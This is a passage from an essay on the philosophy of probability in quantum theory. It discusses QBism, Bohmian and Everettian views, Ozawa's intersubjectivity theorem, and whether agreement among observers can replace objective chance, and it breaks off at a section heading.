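These probabilities might still reflect ignorance of some hidden fact about each electron. Quantum theory predicts certain patterns in measurements on pairs of distant particles. In 1964, the physicist John Bell showed that particles carrying their results with them could produce these patterns only if measuring one particle affected the other. Experiments have confirmed the patterns.

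The physicist David Bohm's version of the theory has to allow distant particles to affect each other. In it, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion deterministically. As Bacciagaluppi (2013) explains in *A Critic Looks at QBism*, Bohm's theory gives the usual predictions if the particles' positions are spread out as the Born rule describes. The laws of motion don't require this, so the probabilities resemble those of a roulette wheel.

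Bacciagaluppi thinks personalists could accept Bohm's wave as a physical thing. Like the distribution of weight in a coin, it would be an objective fact that people use to set their credences, but not itself a probability. He suggests the same for theories in which the quantum state changes at random. Whether quantum states are real is therefore a separate question from whether chances are real.

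Hugh Everett's version, often called the many-worlds interpretation, is also deterministic. When someone measures a spin, both results occur, each in its own branch of the world with its own version of the observer. It is then hard to say what a probability of 3/4 refers to. David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that a rational person who is about to branch must still use the Born rule to weigh the branches when making decisions, which would make the weights chances in Lewis's sense. Critics deny that rationality requires this. Bacciagaluppi suggests that Everettians could use the weights simply because they have worked well so far.

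### The Born rule as advice

The physicists Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed Quantum Bayesianism, which later became QBism. Caves eventually left the project. According to DeBrota and Stacey, the full name was dropped because there are too many kinds of Bayesian. The physicist David Mermin joked that the B should stand for Bruno de Finetti.

In *QBism, Where Next?*, Fuchs (2023) adapts de Finetti's slogan to say that "quantum states do not exist". He means that an electron's quantum state is one person's credences about what they will experience if they act on the electron, not a property of the electron itself. Two physicists can assign different states to the same electron without either being wrong.

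Fuchs says that if states are only credences, the Born rule is a rule for how a person's credences about different possible experiments should be related. He shows this with a reference measurement, one whose probabilities are enough to specify the whole state. For a spin, the best kind has four possible results. Suppose Paula is certain that an electron would give "up" in a vertical measurement. If she decided to make the reference measurement first and the vertical measurement afterwards, her credences should be as follows.

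| Reference result | Credence in that result | Credence in "up" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If she makes both measurements, the ordinary rules of probability give "up" a probability of (1/2 × 1) + 3 × (1/6 × 1/3) = 2/3. If she skips the reference measurement, her credence in "up" is 1. Someone who thought the electron already had one of the four results, and that the reference measurement would reveal it without disturbing anything, would give "up" a probability of 2/3 in both cases.

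The Born rule connects the two experiments. For a spin, it becomes

Q(up) = the sum, over the four results R, of [3P(R) − 1/2] × P(up given R),

where Q(up) is the credence in "up" without the reference measurement. In Paula's case, the number in square brackets is 1 for result A and 0 for the others, so Q(up) = 1.

Nobody could make a Dutch book against a person who ignored this formula, because the two experiments are alternatives and bets on one can't be combined with bets on the other. QBism therefore goes beyond de Finetti, who thought coherence was the only universal requirement on credences. Fuchs says people in a different kind of world would do better to follow a different rule. The probabilities are personal, but it is a fact about our world that everyone does well to connect them by this formula.

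But the general form of the formula is not unique to quantum theory. *Redesigning quantum theory* shows that similar rules hold in many other possible theories, and can apply even where a classical explanation is available. QBists therefore still have to find out what distinguishes the quantum version.

### Personal results and fallible certainty

QBists also regard the result of a measurement as personal. For Fuchs, someone makes a measurement whenever they act on the outside world and the consequences matter to them. The result is the experience that follows. He treats the measuring device as an extension of the person who uses it.

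He uses this idea to deal with a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. Wigner's friend measures a spin in a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result. Wigner, outside, describes the whole laboratory with a quantum state that doesn't single out either result. According to QBism, neither is mistaken, because each state describes the expectations of the person who assigns it.

In QBism, even a probability of 1 is only a judgment. Fuchs imagines a woman who has considered everything she knows about her future husband and is certain he will be faithful. Her lawyer still advises a prenuptial agreement, because her certainty doesn't prevent him from cheating. Similarly, a physicist who has just measured "up" is certain that repeating the measurement will give "up" again, but nothing in nature guarantees it.

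QBists need this claim to avoid influences that travel instantly across space. Suppose Paula and Quentin each have one of two particles that always give opposite results when measured along the same direction. Paula gets "up" and becomes certain that Quentin's particle would give "down". If her certainty required a new fact about his particle, her measurement would have changed something far away. According to QBism, only her expectations have changed.

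### An indeterministic world without chances

Stacey (2018), in *QBism and the Ithaca Desiderata*, describes the QBist world as one of "objective, irreducible indeterminism". This is a weaker claim than belief in chance. If a decay is undetermined, nothing earlier settles when it will happen. Believers in chance add that something earlier fixes how probable it is, and QBists reject this addition.

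In *Quantum Bayesianism*, Timpson (2007) describes what such a world might be like. Small objects have powers to produce various events when they meet, but no law determines which event will occur or how probable each one is. Large objects can still behave regularly, because small-scale irregularities may cancel out.

This picture is consistent, but it makes stable frequencies puzzling. About 400 in a million radium atoms decay each year. If nothing in the world makes that number more likely than 4 or 40,000, it is unclear why the irregularities in individual decays keep averaging out to about the same number. Stacey thinks people should look for something objective in the Born rule, which connects probabilities, rather than in the probabilities' values. But the Born rule alone doesn't imply that anyone should expect 400 decays.

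### "Unknown" quantum states

Physicists often talk about finding out an unknown quantum state. They take a machine that emits electrons, measure the spin of many of them along different directions, and work out the state from the frequencies of the outcomes. A QBist can't take this talk of an unknown state literally, because in QBism a state consists of somebody's credences.

Caves, Fuchs and Schack solved this problem with a quantum version of de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable trials. Timpson notes that other people had already proved versions of it, but these three were the first to use it in the debate about what quantum states are. Suppose Paula's credences about the electrons don't depend on their order, and would not do so however many the machine emitted. There is then exactly one way to write the state she assigns to n electrons as

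ρ⁽ⁿ⁾ = ∫ P(ρ) (ρ ⊗ ρ ⊗ … ⊗ ρ) dρ.

The symbol ⊗ combines the states of separate electrons, and P(ρ) is the weight on each possible state ρ. Paula therefore has the same expectations as she would if the machine gave every electron the same state and she didn't know which one.

As in the classical case, the theorem applies only to a series that could always continue, so it doesn't cover a pair of particles that always give opposite results.

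The theorem also helps to explain why physicists agree. Suppose Paula gives equal weight to the possibilities that the machine makes "up" certain and that it makes "right" certain, while Quentin gives them weights of 0.01 and 0.99. They measure ten electrons along the vertical direction and all ten give "up". This result is certain if the first possibility is true and has probability 1/1,024 if the second is, so Paula's weight on the first rises to 0.999 and Quentin's to 0.91. After another ten "up" results, Quentin's is 0.9999. Each can then say that they have discovered the machine's state, though a QBist would say that their credences have converged.

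Timpson calls these results impressive because they show that the laws of quantum mechanics don't by themselves establish that objective probabilities exist. He adds that, like de Finetti's theorem, the results show only how idealised people could come to agree. Real physicists may not reason this way, or may take too long to agree.

Paula and Quentin must also agree about the measuring device. If Quentin thought it was on its side and measured right or left, the same data would lead him to assign a different quantum state. For QBists, what a device measures is a personal judgment, so agreement about states depends on earlier agreement about devices.

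### One result that drives two people apart

Shared data can also destroy existing agreement. Fuchs gives an example that we can describe using the spins of two particles. Paula and Quentin both give a weight of 1/2 to a state in which each particle is certain to give "up". Paula gives the other half to a state in which each is certain to give "right", and Quentin to one in which each is certain to give "left".

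They measure the first particle along the vertical direction. Both have a credence of 1/4 in "down", and they get "down". This rules out the state they both considered possible. Paula's credence that the second particle would give "right" rises from 3/4 to 1, while Quentin's falls from 1/4 to 0, so he is now certain that it would give "left".

Some physicists have proposed tests for whether two states could represent different people's knowledge of the same system. Paula's and Quentin's states pass these tests before someone measures the second particle and fail them afterwards. Fuchs concludes that physics doesn't require people's states to be compatible. As long as each person's credences were coherent and followed the Born rule, neither has made a mistake, even after the measurement.

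The example doesn't depend on anything specific to quantum theory. From the start, Quentin gave probability 0 to "down" followed by "right", while Paula gave it 1/4, so the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem failed. Two people with different theories about a pair of coins could disagree in the same way.

Tests would quickly distinguish between their forecasts. If the second particle gives "right", a sceptic who bet against Quentin's forecast wins an unlimited amount. Fuchs can still refuse to call that credence false, but other physicists would have good reason to stop trusting Quentin.

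### Do observers share their results?

So far, Paula and Quentin have seen the same results. It is not clear that this is possible if results are personal, but a theorem by the physicist Masanao Ozawa seems to show that their results must agree. In the theorem, two meters interact with an electron. Each is accurate, meaning that it shows each result with the same probability as a direct measurement would, whatever the electron's initial state. Ozawa proved that two such meters show the same result with probability 1.

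This is surprising, because two fair dice have equal probabilities but usually land on different numbers. *When will two agents agree on a quantum measurement outcome?* (Schack, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof.

1. If the electron is certain to give "up", both meters must show "up", since each is accurate for every initial state.
2. If it is certain to give "down", both meters must show "down" for the same reason.
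3. Any other state is a superposition, a weighted sum of these two states. The interaction acts on each part of the sum separately, so the result is a weighted sum of "both meters show up" and "both meters show down".
4. The sum contains no part in which the meters differ, so the Born rule gives that a probability of 0.

Khrennikov (2023) argues in *Ozawa's Intersubjectivity Theorem as objection to QBism individual agent perspective* that if two people each read one of the meters, they must get the same result, so the result can't be personal. He suggests that QBists replace individual agents with a single universal agent and attribute any differences between people's results to noise in imprecise measurements.

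Schack replies that, for a QBist, the theorem concerns one person, Paula, who is considering reading both meters herself and should expect them to match. The theorem doesn't mention two people, so Khrennikov has to add the assumption that the two readings belong to different observers, which QBism denied in the first place. This is a good defence against the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why different physicists report the same results.

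Schack therefore describes agreement as something people can work for. Before an experiment, Paula can inspect Quentin's device, ask which states and probabilities he assigns, and judge how skilled he is. She may conclude that, whatever the electron's state, she should be exactly as confident that he will report a given result as that she will get it herself. If she then measures "up", the state she now assigns to the electron makes "up" certain, so she must be certain that he will report "up". If she thinks he is a careless experimenter, she needn't expect their results to agree.

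Zwirn (2024), in *Is Intersubjectivity Proven?*, criticises both sides. He regards Ozawa's theorem as a restatement of the familiar correlations between entangled particles. In his view, the theorem doesn't show that observers share results unless the quantum state describes the same reality for everyone, so Khrennikov can't use it against people who deny this. He also thinks Schack's position rules out real agreement. If every action on the world is a measurement with a personal result, so is asking Quentin a question. When Paula hears him say "up", that is her experience, not his. Zwirn complains that QBists tend to forget this when they discuss conversation, and he thinks they should stop trying to preserve shared results.

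Bacciagaluppi had raised a similar problem about the pair of particles that give opposite results. When Paula and Quentin meet, they find their results are opposite. If Quentin already had his result before Paula asked, two distant events were correlated and QBism doesn't explain why. If he didn't, it is hard to see how they could pool their data. Schack accepts something close to the second option, since he says Quentin's answers don't exist until Paula asks for them.

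QBists deny that this makes them solipsists, people who think that only their own mind exists. They assume an outside world from the start, and that world can surprise them. DeBrota and Stacey quote Mermin's reply that he can't enter another person's mind, but he can talk to people and infer what they experience. Fuchs adds, following the statistician Dennis Lindley, that other people's opinions are data like any other. For example, a forecaster who is always wrong about whether it will rain is very useful to someone who knows this.

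Adlam (2023), in *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?*, argues that this is not enough for science. She discusses interpretations, including QBism, on which results exist only relative to an observer. Suppose Quentin measures an electron, and Paula later asks what he saw and measures the electron herself. Quantum theory implies that what she hears will match what she measures, but not that either will match what Quentin saw. Everyone could therefore seem to agree with Paula all her life, even if none of them saw what she thinks they saw.

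If so, Paula can't learn other physicists' results from their reports, and her evidence for quantum theory shrinks to her own experience. Adlam thinks even that evidence may not be reliable, because these interpretations don't explain what makes someone the same observer from one moment to the next. Such an interpretation would undermine our reasons for believing the theory it interprets. Adlam doesn't object to people using QBism to guide their predictions while they wait for a description of reality.

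Mermin's reply helps only partly. Everyone has to infer what other people experience, but we usually justify the inference by supposing that the same events affect us all. QBists assume a common world but say little about how it coordinates people's results. Fuchs tentatively suggests another possible solution, in which a team of scientists who share notebooks and calculations could count as a single agent. This resembles Gillies's idea of a probability that belongs to a group, but it doesn't explain how the members came to share their results.

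This matters more to the agreement proposal than the dispute about quantum states does, because the proposal requires people to agree on frequency estimates after seeing the same data. If no two people can see the same data, Paula can establish only that the reports she hears agree with her.

### When quantum observers must agree

García Díaz and colleagues ask when two observers can openly disagree about a probability, leaving aside the question of what measurement results are. Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't disagree about a probability once their credences are common knowledge. In the quantum version, Paula and Quentin start with the same quantum state, and each measures a different part of the system. Common certainty of each other's probabilities for some property replaces common knowledge.

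The answer depends on whether the measurements commute, which roughly means that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. If Paula's and Quentin's measurements commute with each other and with a measurement of the property, their probabilities must be equal. If one of their measurements doesn't commute with a measurement of the property, Paula and Quentin can be commonly certain that they disagree. García Díaz and colleagues construct an example and show that storing the results in an ordinary, classical record restores agreement. This may be why such disagreements don't cause problems in laboratories, where people routinely record their results.

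They also prove that, whether or not the measurements commute, Paula can't be certain of a property while also being certain that Quentin is certain of its opposite. Fuchs's example, in which one person had a credence of 1 and the other 0, is consistent with this theorem because his two people started with different states, while the theorem assumes a shared starting state. For a QBist, that assumption is as hard to justify as Aumann's common prior.

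### Explanation, certainty and evidence

Timpson defends QBism against several common criticisms but thinks it has serious difficulties, including one about explanation. Physicists explain why sodium conducts electricity by describing the states that its electrons can occupy. If there are no facts about these states, the explanation seems to show only why people expect sodium to conduct, when we want to know why it does.

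DeBrota and Stacey answer that QBism loses no explanatory power on any reasonable notion of explanation. Fuchs hopes to explain why the world makes quantum theory such a good guide, but he presents this as a goal QBists have not yet reached. Until they do, the usual explanation of sodium is better. Bacciagaluppi suggests that personalists could accept quantum states as physical things. This would keep the usual explanation without bringing back chances, but QBists would have to give up one of their central claims.

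Another difficulty concerns certainty. A QBist who has just measured "up" must be willing to say, "I am certain that the next result will be up, but it is not certain that it will be." Timpson compares this with a remark the philosopher G. E. Moore found paradoxical, "It is raining, but I don't believe it." Caves, Fuchs and Schack replied that certainty belongs to the person and not to the electron. Timpson agrees that someone can be certain of what nothing guarantees, as gamblers sometimes are, but he finds it irrational to remain certain while admitting that nothing guarantees it.

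QBists could reply that nobody should be perfectly certain about a real electron, since the device might fail. On this view, quantum states that assign probability 1 to a result are useful idealisations, as exact credences were for de Finetti. A physicist with a credence of 0.999999 can admit without paradox that the result isn't guaranteed. This seems a better answer than the prenuptial agreement, though it conflicts with Fuchs's insistence that a probability of 1 means staking everything.

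Timpson raises the objection that matters most to personalists in general. He asks why collecting data helps people cope with the world if there are no objective probabilities for the data to reveal. Replying that people who learn from data simply do better only restates the fact that needs explaining. A believer in chance can explain it by saying that the data bring people's credences closer to the chances.

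Bacciagaluppi accepts on the personalist's behalf that a method's past success does not guarantee its future reliability. Believers in chance lack a similar guarantee, because they must assume that chances are good guides to what will happen. But they have a single assumption that would explain many successes, while QBists have to accept those successes without such an assumption.

Bacciagaluppi also thinks that the QBist formula assumes part of what it should explain. Physicists can measure the same property with different procedures, some of which disturb the particle more than others. The formula gives a result the same probability whichever procedure someone uses, though coherence doesn't require this. In Fuchs's later account, a person treats two procedures as the same measurement only if they already have the same credences about what each would show after every reference result. This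 partly explains why the probabilities are the same, but people must still accept that these credences are all that matters.

### Two middle positions

Srednicki stays close to QBism but is willing to call probabilities objective when almost all observers agree on them, even though they began as individual credences. He applies this idea to quantum states. After enough measurements, physicists will assign nearly the same state to a machine's electrons unless their priors are too steep, so the resulting probabilities count as objective in his sense.

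Srednicki's mathematics is consistent with that of Caves, Fuchs and Schack, so they differ mainly over the significance of the agreement. His position is very close to the agreement proposal. On his view, objectivity is a matter of degree, and a machine whose electrons nobody has measured may have no objective probabilities yet.

In 2024, the philosopher Philipp Berghofer proposed that quantum probabilities are objective degrees of justification. On this view, a probability of 3/4 for "up" measures how strongly a person's experience justifies them in expecting "up", not how strongly they actually expect it. The probability is still relative to a person, as in QBism, but that person can be wrong about it. The idea resembles Keynes's view that evidence determines a reasonable credence, and it raises the same question of whether evidence always supports exactly one number. The Born rule doesn't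 settle that question, because it only connects a person's probabilities with one another.

The three views differ on the two people who became certain of opposite results after measuring "down". For Fuchs, neither has made a mistake. On Srednicki's view, there is no objective probability of "right" until more data have led most observers to agree. Measuring more pairs from the same source would probably produce that agreement quickly. On Berghofer's view, if the two have had the same relevant experience, at least one of them is already more certain than that experience justifies.

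## Can everyone agree and still be wrong about a chance?

Srednicki accepted that a machine's electrons may have no objective probabilities until people have measured enough of them to agree. Many physicists and philosophers think instead that people come to agree about a chance because they have discovered something that was already true. Four arguments support this view, and if any one succeeds, agreement is not enough to replace chance.

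### A loaded die that nobody throws

Suppose a die has a hidden weight. Dice weighted this way show a six about a quarter of the time, but nobody knows this die is weighted, and everyone gives a six a probability of 1/6. Someone melts the die down before anyone has thrown it.

1. If the chance of a six is the figure people agree on, this die had a 1/6 chance of showing a six.
2. Because of the weight, its chance of showing a six was higher than 1/6.
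3. So the chance of a six is not the figure people agree on.

David Wallace points out that people can mistakenly believe a loaded die is fair. He finds it hard to see how they could be wrong if the probability only reflected their own judgments (quoted in Brown and Ben Porath, 2020, *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*).

This seems decisive against defining chance as actual agreement. A defender of the agreement proposal can say instead that the chance is the figure people would have agreed on if they had known about the weight. On that definition, their mistake is about an ordinary physical fact. This is a good answer for dice, because people have thrown other loaded dice and know what a weight does. It helps less with the first object of its kind, since even people who knew its structure might not agree on how it would behave.

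Physicists also accept that they could all be wrong about a figure they agree on. Measurements of carbon-14's half-life made up to 1961 ranged from about 4,700 to 7,200 years. Physicists now discard them and put the half-life at 5,700 years, give or take 30. When Brown and Ben Porath wrote, the two standard ways of measuring how long a neutron lasts gave results that differed by four standard deviations, far more than random error would normally produce. Neutrons presumably have an average lifetime even while physicists disagree about what it is.

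The physicist Richard Feynman was suspicious of this way of thinking. He defined a probability as our estimate of the most likely frequency in future trials, which is close to a frequency estimate. When physicists toss a roughly fair coin N times and use the observed frequency as the probability, they usually give it an error of 1/(2√N), or 0.01 for 2,500 tosses. Quoting an error suggests that there is a true probability the experiment may have missed. Feynman thought nobody could make that idea consistent, and he preferred to call probability "in a sense subjective".

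A defender can add an account of error to this. Physicists who rely on a faulty detector are wrong about the frequencies that better detectors would record, and this is a real mistake whether or not there are chances. But the die that is never thrown has no future frequencies, so no one can be wrong about them.

### Half-lives before there were people

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the example of tritium, which has a half-life of about 4,499 days. He says this figure "has nothing to do with the existence or otherwise of cognizers" (beings that can know things). Radioactive atoms were decaying long before people existed. If half-lives depended on agreement, those atoms would not have had any, but physicists use the same half-lives for that time as for today.

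Carbon dating works only if carbon-14 decayed at the same rate before anyone had heard of it. On that assumption, a piece of wood that contains a quarter of its original carbon-14 is two half-lives old, or about 11,400 years.

Personalists reply that a belief can exist only in someone's head and still be about a time when no one existed. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a person with a calculator. The calculator works out 2 + 3 in its circuits, but the sum isn't about the circuits, and damaging them wouldn't change what 2 + 3 equals. Similarly, someone who gives a lottery ticket a probability of one in a hundred million is thinking about the lottery, not their own brain, so they don't expect to improve their odds by becoming more optimistic.

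A personalist can therefore have a credence of 1/2 that any given carbon-14 atom in a prehistoric tree decayed within 5,700 years. This avoids the absurd conclusion that there were no half-lives before there were physicists, but only if a statement about a half-life expresses an opinion about atoms. Someone who thinks the statement reports what physicists agree on is still left with that conclusion.

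### Why separate laboratories get the same answer

Gillies pointed out in 1972 that physics textbooks list the probabilities of radioactive decay alongside atomic weights. Competent physicists agree on both without making any bets. Suppose two laboratories that never communicate each watch a million radium atoms for a year. Both count about 400 decays and arrive at a probability of 0.0004. Their agreement and the matching counts both need an explanation. If every radium atom has a 0.0004 chance of decaying within a year, that seems to explain both. The agreement can't explain the counts, because the laboratories agreed only after counting.

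A personalist can easily explain why the laboratories agree. They saw similar frequencies. Brown and Ben Porath, who favor a subjective view of probability, also accept it as an objective fact that nature contains set-ups that produce fairly stable frequencies, but they doubt that we need to posit chances as well.

The structure of atoms affects how often they decay. Carbon-14 long puzzled physicists because its half-life is many times longer than those of other light isotopes that decay in the same way. In 2011, Maris and colleagues used a supercomputer to show that interactions between the particles in its nucleus account for the difference. A believer in chance and a personalist would disagree about whether this result shows what the chance of decay depends on or only what the decays depend on.

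Chances also explain less than they seem to, so people who believe in them still need credences. If each radium atom has a chance of 0.0004 of decaying, the probability that between 340 and 460 atoms in a million decay is more than 99%. But every number from zero to a million remains possible, so every measurement ever made could be a fluke. Physicists are confident that this has not happened. Brown and Ben Porath argue that this confidence must itself be a credence, because basing it on further frequencies would lead to an endless regress.

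This reply doesn't fully meet the demand for an explanation. A believer in chance can say that something about the atoms made 400 decays likely, while a personalist can say only that the atoms have a certain structure and that people who know about it expect 400 decays. Of the four arguments, this is the hardest for defenders of the agreement proposal to answer.

### "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high"

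A commenter on the essay by Herrmann and colleagues objects that subjective theories give this sentence the wrong meaning. The speaker had ignored some evidence because of wishful thinking and is now admitting the mistake. If "probability" meant the speaker's credence, the sentence would mean that this credence was low but actually high, which is a contradiction.

Defining chance as a group's agreement instead of one person's credence doesn't explain how everyone can be wrong about a chance. Under that definition, "We all thought the chance was low, but it was high" would mean that the group agreed on both a low figure and a high one. But the sentence makes sense, and it means more than that the group changed its mind.

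Cian Dorr's seminar notes *Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood* (2006) describe related problems for the view that believing the chance of heads is 0.62 is the same as having a credence of 0.62 in heads. On that view, Lewis's example of someone who has this credence but is certain the chance is not 0.62 would be impossible. Nobody could be unsure about a chance either, since everyone would believe it was equal to their own credence. Schwarz adds that people who are unsure about a chance are not unsure about anyone's beliefs. If they were, almost all of science would be a branch of psychology.

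De Finetti could say that people should stop talking this way. In his view, new evidence replaces an earlier credence rather than correcting it. This is reasonable when someone's first opinion was a sensible response to limited information, but it doesn't fit the wishful thinker, who already had the evidence and is admitting an error.

### Projecting expectations onto the world

Hume held that when people see one kind of event regularly follow another, they come to expect the second after the first and then take this expectation for a necessary connection between the events. The philosopher Simon Blackburn calls this projection. The state of mind itself describes nothing, but people come to express it in statements that they argue over and call true or false.

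According to projectivists, someone who says "the chance of heads is one half" expresses a pattern in their expectations but doesn't report having it. In the same way, "ouch" expresses pain, while "I am in pain" reports it. Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism because he wants to keep the way realists talk without assuming the special facts they believe in.

Spohn remarks in *Chance and Necessity* that projectivism may sound attractive but tends to lack detail. Schwarz provides some of that detail for chance. He starts with a person's credences about outcomes and uses de Finetti's representation theorem to extend them to pairs of an outcome and a hypothesis about the chance. Suppose Paula's credences about a coin are exchangeable, and the theorem represents them as giving equal weight to a 0.5 and a 0.8 chance of heads. Her credences about the first two tosses are then as follows.

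| | HH | HT | TH | TT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads is 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Chance of heads is 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Credence in the outcome | 0.445 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 1 |

The bottom row gives Paula's credences about outcomes alone. The two rows above it split each of them between the chance hypotheses, and her credences about longer series determine the split.

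Paula can now be unsure about the chance. Her credence in heads on the first toss is 0.445 + 0.205 = 0.65, but she is certain that the chance is not 0.65. She also has credences about chances and outcomes together, such as 0.32 that the chance is 0.8 and both tosses will land heads. If both tosses land heads, her credence that the chance is 0.8 rises to 0.32/0.445, or about 0.72.

This answers the argument from meaning. Suppose someone starts out almost sure that the chance of heads is 0.5 and, after many tosses, becomes almost sure that it is 0.8. The hypothesis that it is 0.8 covers all the tosses, including those made before the person changed their mind. So they can say that they used to think the chance was 0.5 but it was 0.8 all along.

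Schwarz answers the argument from independence in a similar way. In a more realistic version of the table, the outcomes would be complete histories of the world, including everything people believe. Paula can then assess the statement "If our beliefs about chance were different, the chances would be different", and she should reject it unless she thinks human opinion affects coins. She can also accept that everyone might be wrong about a half-life and never find out.

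Dorr had earlier suggested a similar use of pairs and argued for it in his talk *Expressivism about Chance* (2009). Suppose some Martians always give a strangely low credence to a coin landing heads exactly half the time. We would naturally say that they have odd beliefs about chance. Someone who defines chance as a fact about the world's history, as the best-system account does, may have to say that the Martians' word doesn't mean "chance". A projectivist can say that the Martians really disagree with us, because they express different expectations about the same coins.

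### How firmly people agree

Jeffrey thought chances were projections of the "robust" features of people's credences, which raises the question of what makes a credence robust. Brian Skyrms's answer is resilience, the stability of a probability when people take account of further information. To measure how resilient a probability of x is, choose a range of possible further information and find the item that would move the probability furthest from x. Then

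resilience = 1 − the largest difference from x.

Three people can all have a credence of 0.5 in heads but differ greatly in how resilient that credence is. Suppose the only further information is how another toss of the same coin landed.

- Someone who is certain that the coin is fair stays at 0.5, so the resilience is 1.
- Someone who spreads weight evenly over the possible chances moves to 2/3 or 1/3, so the resilience is about 0.83.
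- Someone who is certain that the coin has either two heads or two tails moves to 1 or 0, so the resilience is 0.5.

These three people agree about the next toss, but a single result would end their agreement. Agreement must therefore be resilient to resemble knowledge of a chance. The person in Lewis's questionnaire had a resilient credence, which stayed at 50% despite 86 heads in 100 tosses.

That example also shows that a resilient opinion may be a bad one, because resilience measures how firmly people hold an opinion, and stubborn people hold even bad opinions very firmly. Resilience also depends on the range of information considered. If that range includes a report of how the toss in question landed, a credence of 0.5 cannot have a resilience above 0.5.

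Dorr raises another problem with using resilience to define chance. If a probability of 0.5 has a resilience of 1, then by the same formula 0.51 has a resilience of 0.99. Both figures are highly resilient, but the chance can't be both. If we choose the figure with the highest resilience, the second person in the list counts as believing that the chance is 0.5, when they are unsure what it is. Resilience therefore works better as a condition on useful agreement than as a definition of chance.

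### Two half-lives for radium-227

Schwarz imagines two scientists who have seen the same data and are writing textbooks. One says that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds, and the other says 42 years. Each thinks the other is wrong, and a projectivist can take sides too, because they also have expectations about radium. But the second scientist seems wrong in some stronger sense.

Ordinary data would usually end such a dispute quickly. An atom has about a one in 45 million chance of decaying within 42 seconds if the half-life is 42 years, and a 1/2 chance if it is 42 seconds. Even if the second scientist started with a credence of one in a trillion in the shorter half-life and the rest in the longer one, seeing two out of two atoms decay within 42 seconds would raise the credence in the shorter half-life to more than 99%.

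The second scientist can hold out against such evidence only by refusing to treat past and future atoms alike. They might believe, for example, that radium-227 will start to decay much more slowly tomorrow. Data can't refute this belief until tomorrow, but a gambler who then bets against the scientist's forecasts will probably grow rich. If the scientist keeps postponing the change by a day, the gambler can keep winning.

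It is harder to say whether anything makes the second scientist wrong today. Yudkowsky answers that we judge other people's priors using our own, and that this is fine because nobody can judge without a starting point. Someone born 90% confident of winning the lottery will think our figure is mistaken, but we needn't conclude that both figures are equally good. This fairly describes how we judge such people, but the second scientist could use the same argument to defend judging us by their own priors.

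Schwarz therefore departs from de Finetti and suggests a stronger view, that there is a correct prior, or a set of correct priors, which rational people should match. On this view, anyone who still expects a half-life of 42 years after seeing the data has an irrational prior.

### What the ideal judges would have to know

Correct priors are one way to move from what people actually agree on to what they would agree on under ideal conditions. This helps with the cases of the unthrown die and the stubborn scientist, but it may also bring back the kind of objective fact the agreement proposal was meant to avoid.

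Under a modest ideal, people only have to know more ordinary facts. Suppose Quentin has a credence of 0.5 that the next ball from an urn will be red, but 70 of its 100 balls are red. If he learned this, his credence would become 0.7. Jeffrey and Skyrms proposed that a chance is a credence adjusted in this way for the facts of some chosen kind. For the urn, the only objective facts needed are about the balls. However, someone has to choose which facts count, and if those facts include the position of every ball and the path of Quentin's hand, the chance may be 0 or 1. Dorr also points out that, on this proposal, nobody could know all the chosen facts and still be unsure about the chance. Yet a physicist could apparently know the whole past and still wonder whether radium's half-life is slightly longer than the textbook value.

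If correct priors determine what ideal people would believe, there is again an objective fact, but it is a fact about what people ought to expect given their evidence, not an extra property of radium. It is objective in the sense that it is the same for every rational person with the same evidence. This makes the second scientist wrong today, but we would still have to solve Keynes's old problem of how to identify the correct prior. If several priors are correct, ideal people might still disagree. A fact about what people ought to expect also can't cause atoms to decay, so the argument from explanation remains.

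If ideal agreement means what people would agree on at the end of inquiry, it may again depend on an objective fact, in this case a frequency, much as chance does in the best-system account. But if a die is never thrown, even ideal inquirers would have no outcomes to observe.

Spohn deals with such cases by imagining that the history of the world runs infinitely many times under the same chances, and that someone learns every result. With probability 1, a reasonable person's credences would settle on the chances. He uses this to explain why chances should guide credence. Under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, people should trust the credences they expect to have later, if they expect to reach them reasonably. For example, on the assumption that you will give rain a probability of 0.7 after reading tomorrow's weather chart, you should give it 0.7 now. On Spohn's view, following a chance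 means trusting the credence you would have after learning from all those imaginary histories.

This explanation is attractive, but it doesn't eliminate chance, because the imaginary histories are useful only if they all have the same chances as the real one. Spohn admits that even this much evidence doesn't guarantee that people get the chances right, since an endless series could mislead them, though with probability 0. He claims to explain how we understand chances, not to define them in terms of agreement. Anyone who wants to use his ideal to replace chance would first have to explain what the histories have in common.

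Spohn also discusses making projected chances independent of us by letting "chance" refer to whatever our actual standards of reasoning pick out, even when we talk about situations in which people have other standards. Radium would then have the same half-life however people reasoned. Lewis had considered this for his own theory and called it "a cosmetic remedy only", because one could introduce another word whose meaning varied with people's standards, and the dependence would reappear. Spohn accepts that dependence and thinks the remaining objectivity is enough.

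### Something that serves the same purpose

Separating how we learn about probabilities from what they are is especially useful in Everett's version of quantum theory, in which the world branches. The evidence for quantum theory is largely that observed frequencies match its probabilities, so Everettians also need a way to learn from frequencies. *Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold, 2008) therefore develops an account of statistical evidence that applies whether or not the world branches.

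Greaves and Myrvold describe someone who wants to find the best way to bet on a series of experiments. She treats the experiments as exchangeable and is undogmatic, so enough data can change her mind. As results arrive, she learns which betting strategy is best. She is certain that anyone else who is undogmatic and treats the experiments as exchangeable will end up with the same strategy. In a passage that Brown and Ben Porath quote, Greaves and Myrvold say that if this isn't belief in objective chances, it is "something that serves the same purpose".

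Given de Finetti's theorem, this seems right for betting and learning. She hardly differs from a believer in chance even over the possibility of endless misleading data. The believer accepts that it could happen but, like her, gives it a probability of 0.

Brown and Ben Porath reply that the argument shows only that undogmatic people will agree. It doesn't show that the resulting probabilities exist independently of rational people, as Gillies, Maudlin and Wallace want them to. Greaves and Myrvold could accept this, since they leave open what chances are. Their suggestion is best understood as a claim about what belief in chances does for people, and it doesn't explain the stable frequencies.

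### "Not needed" and "not there"

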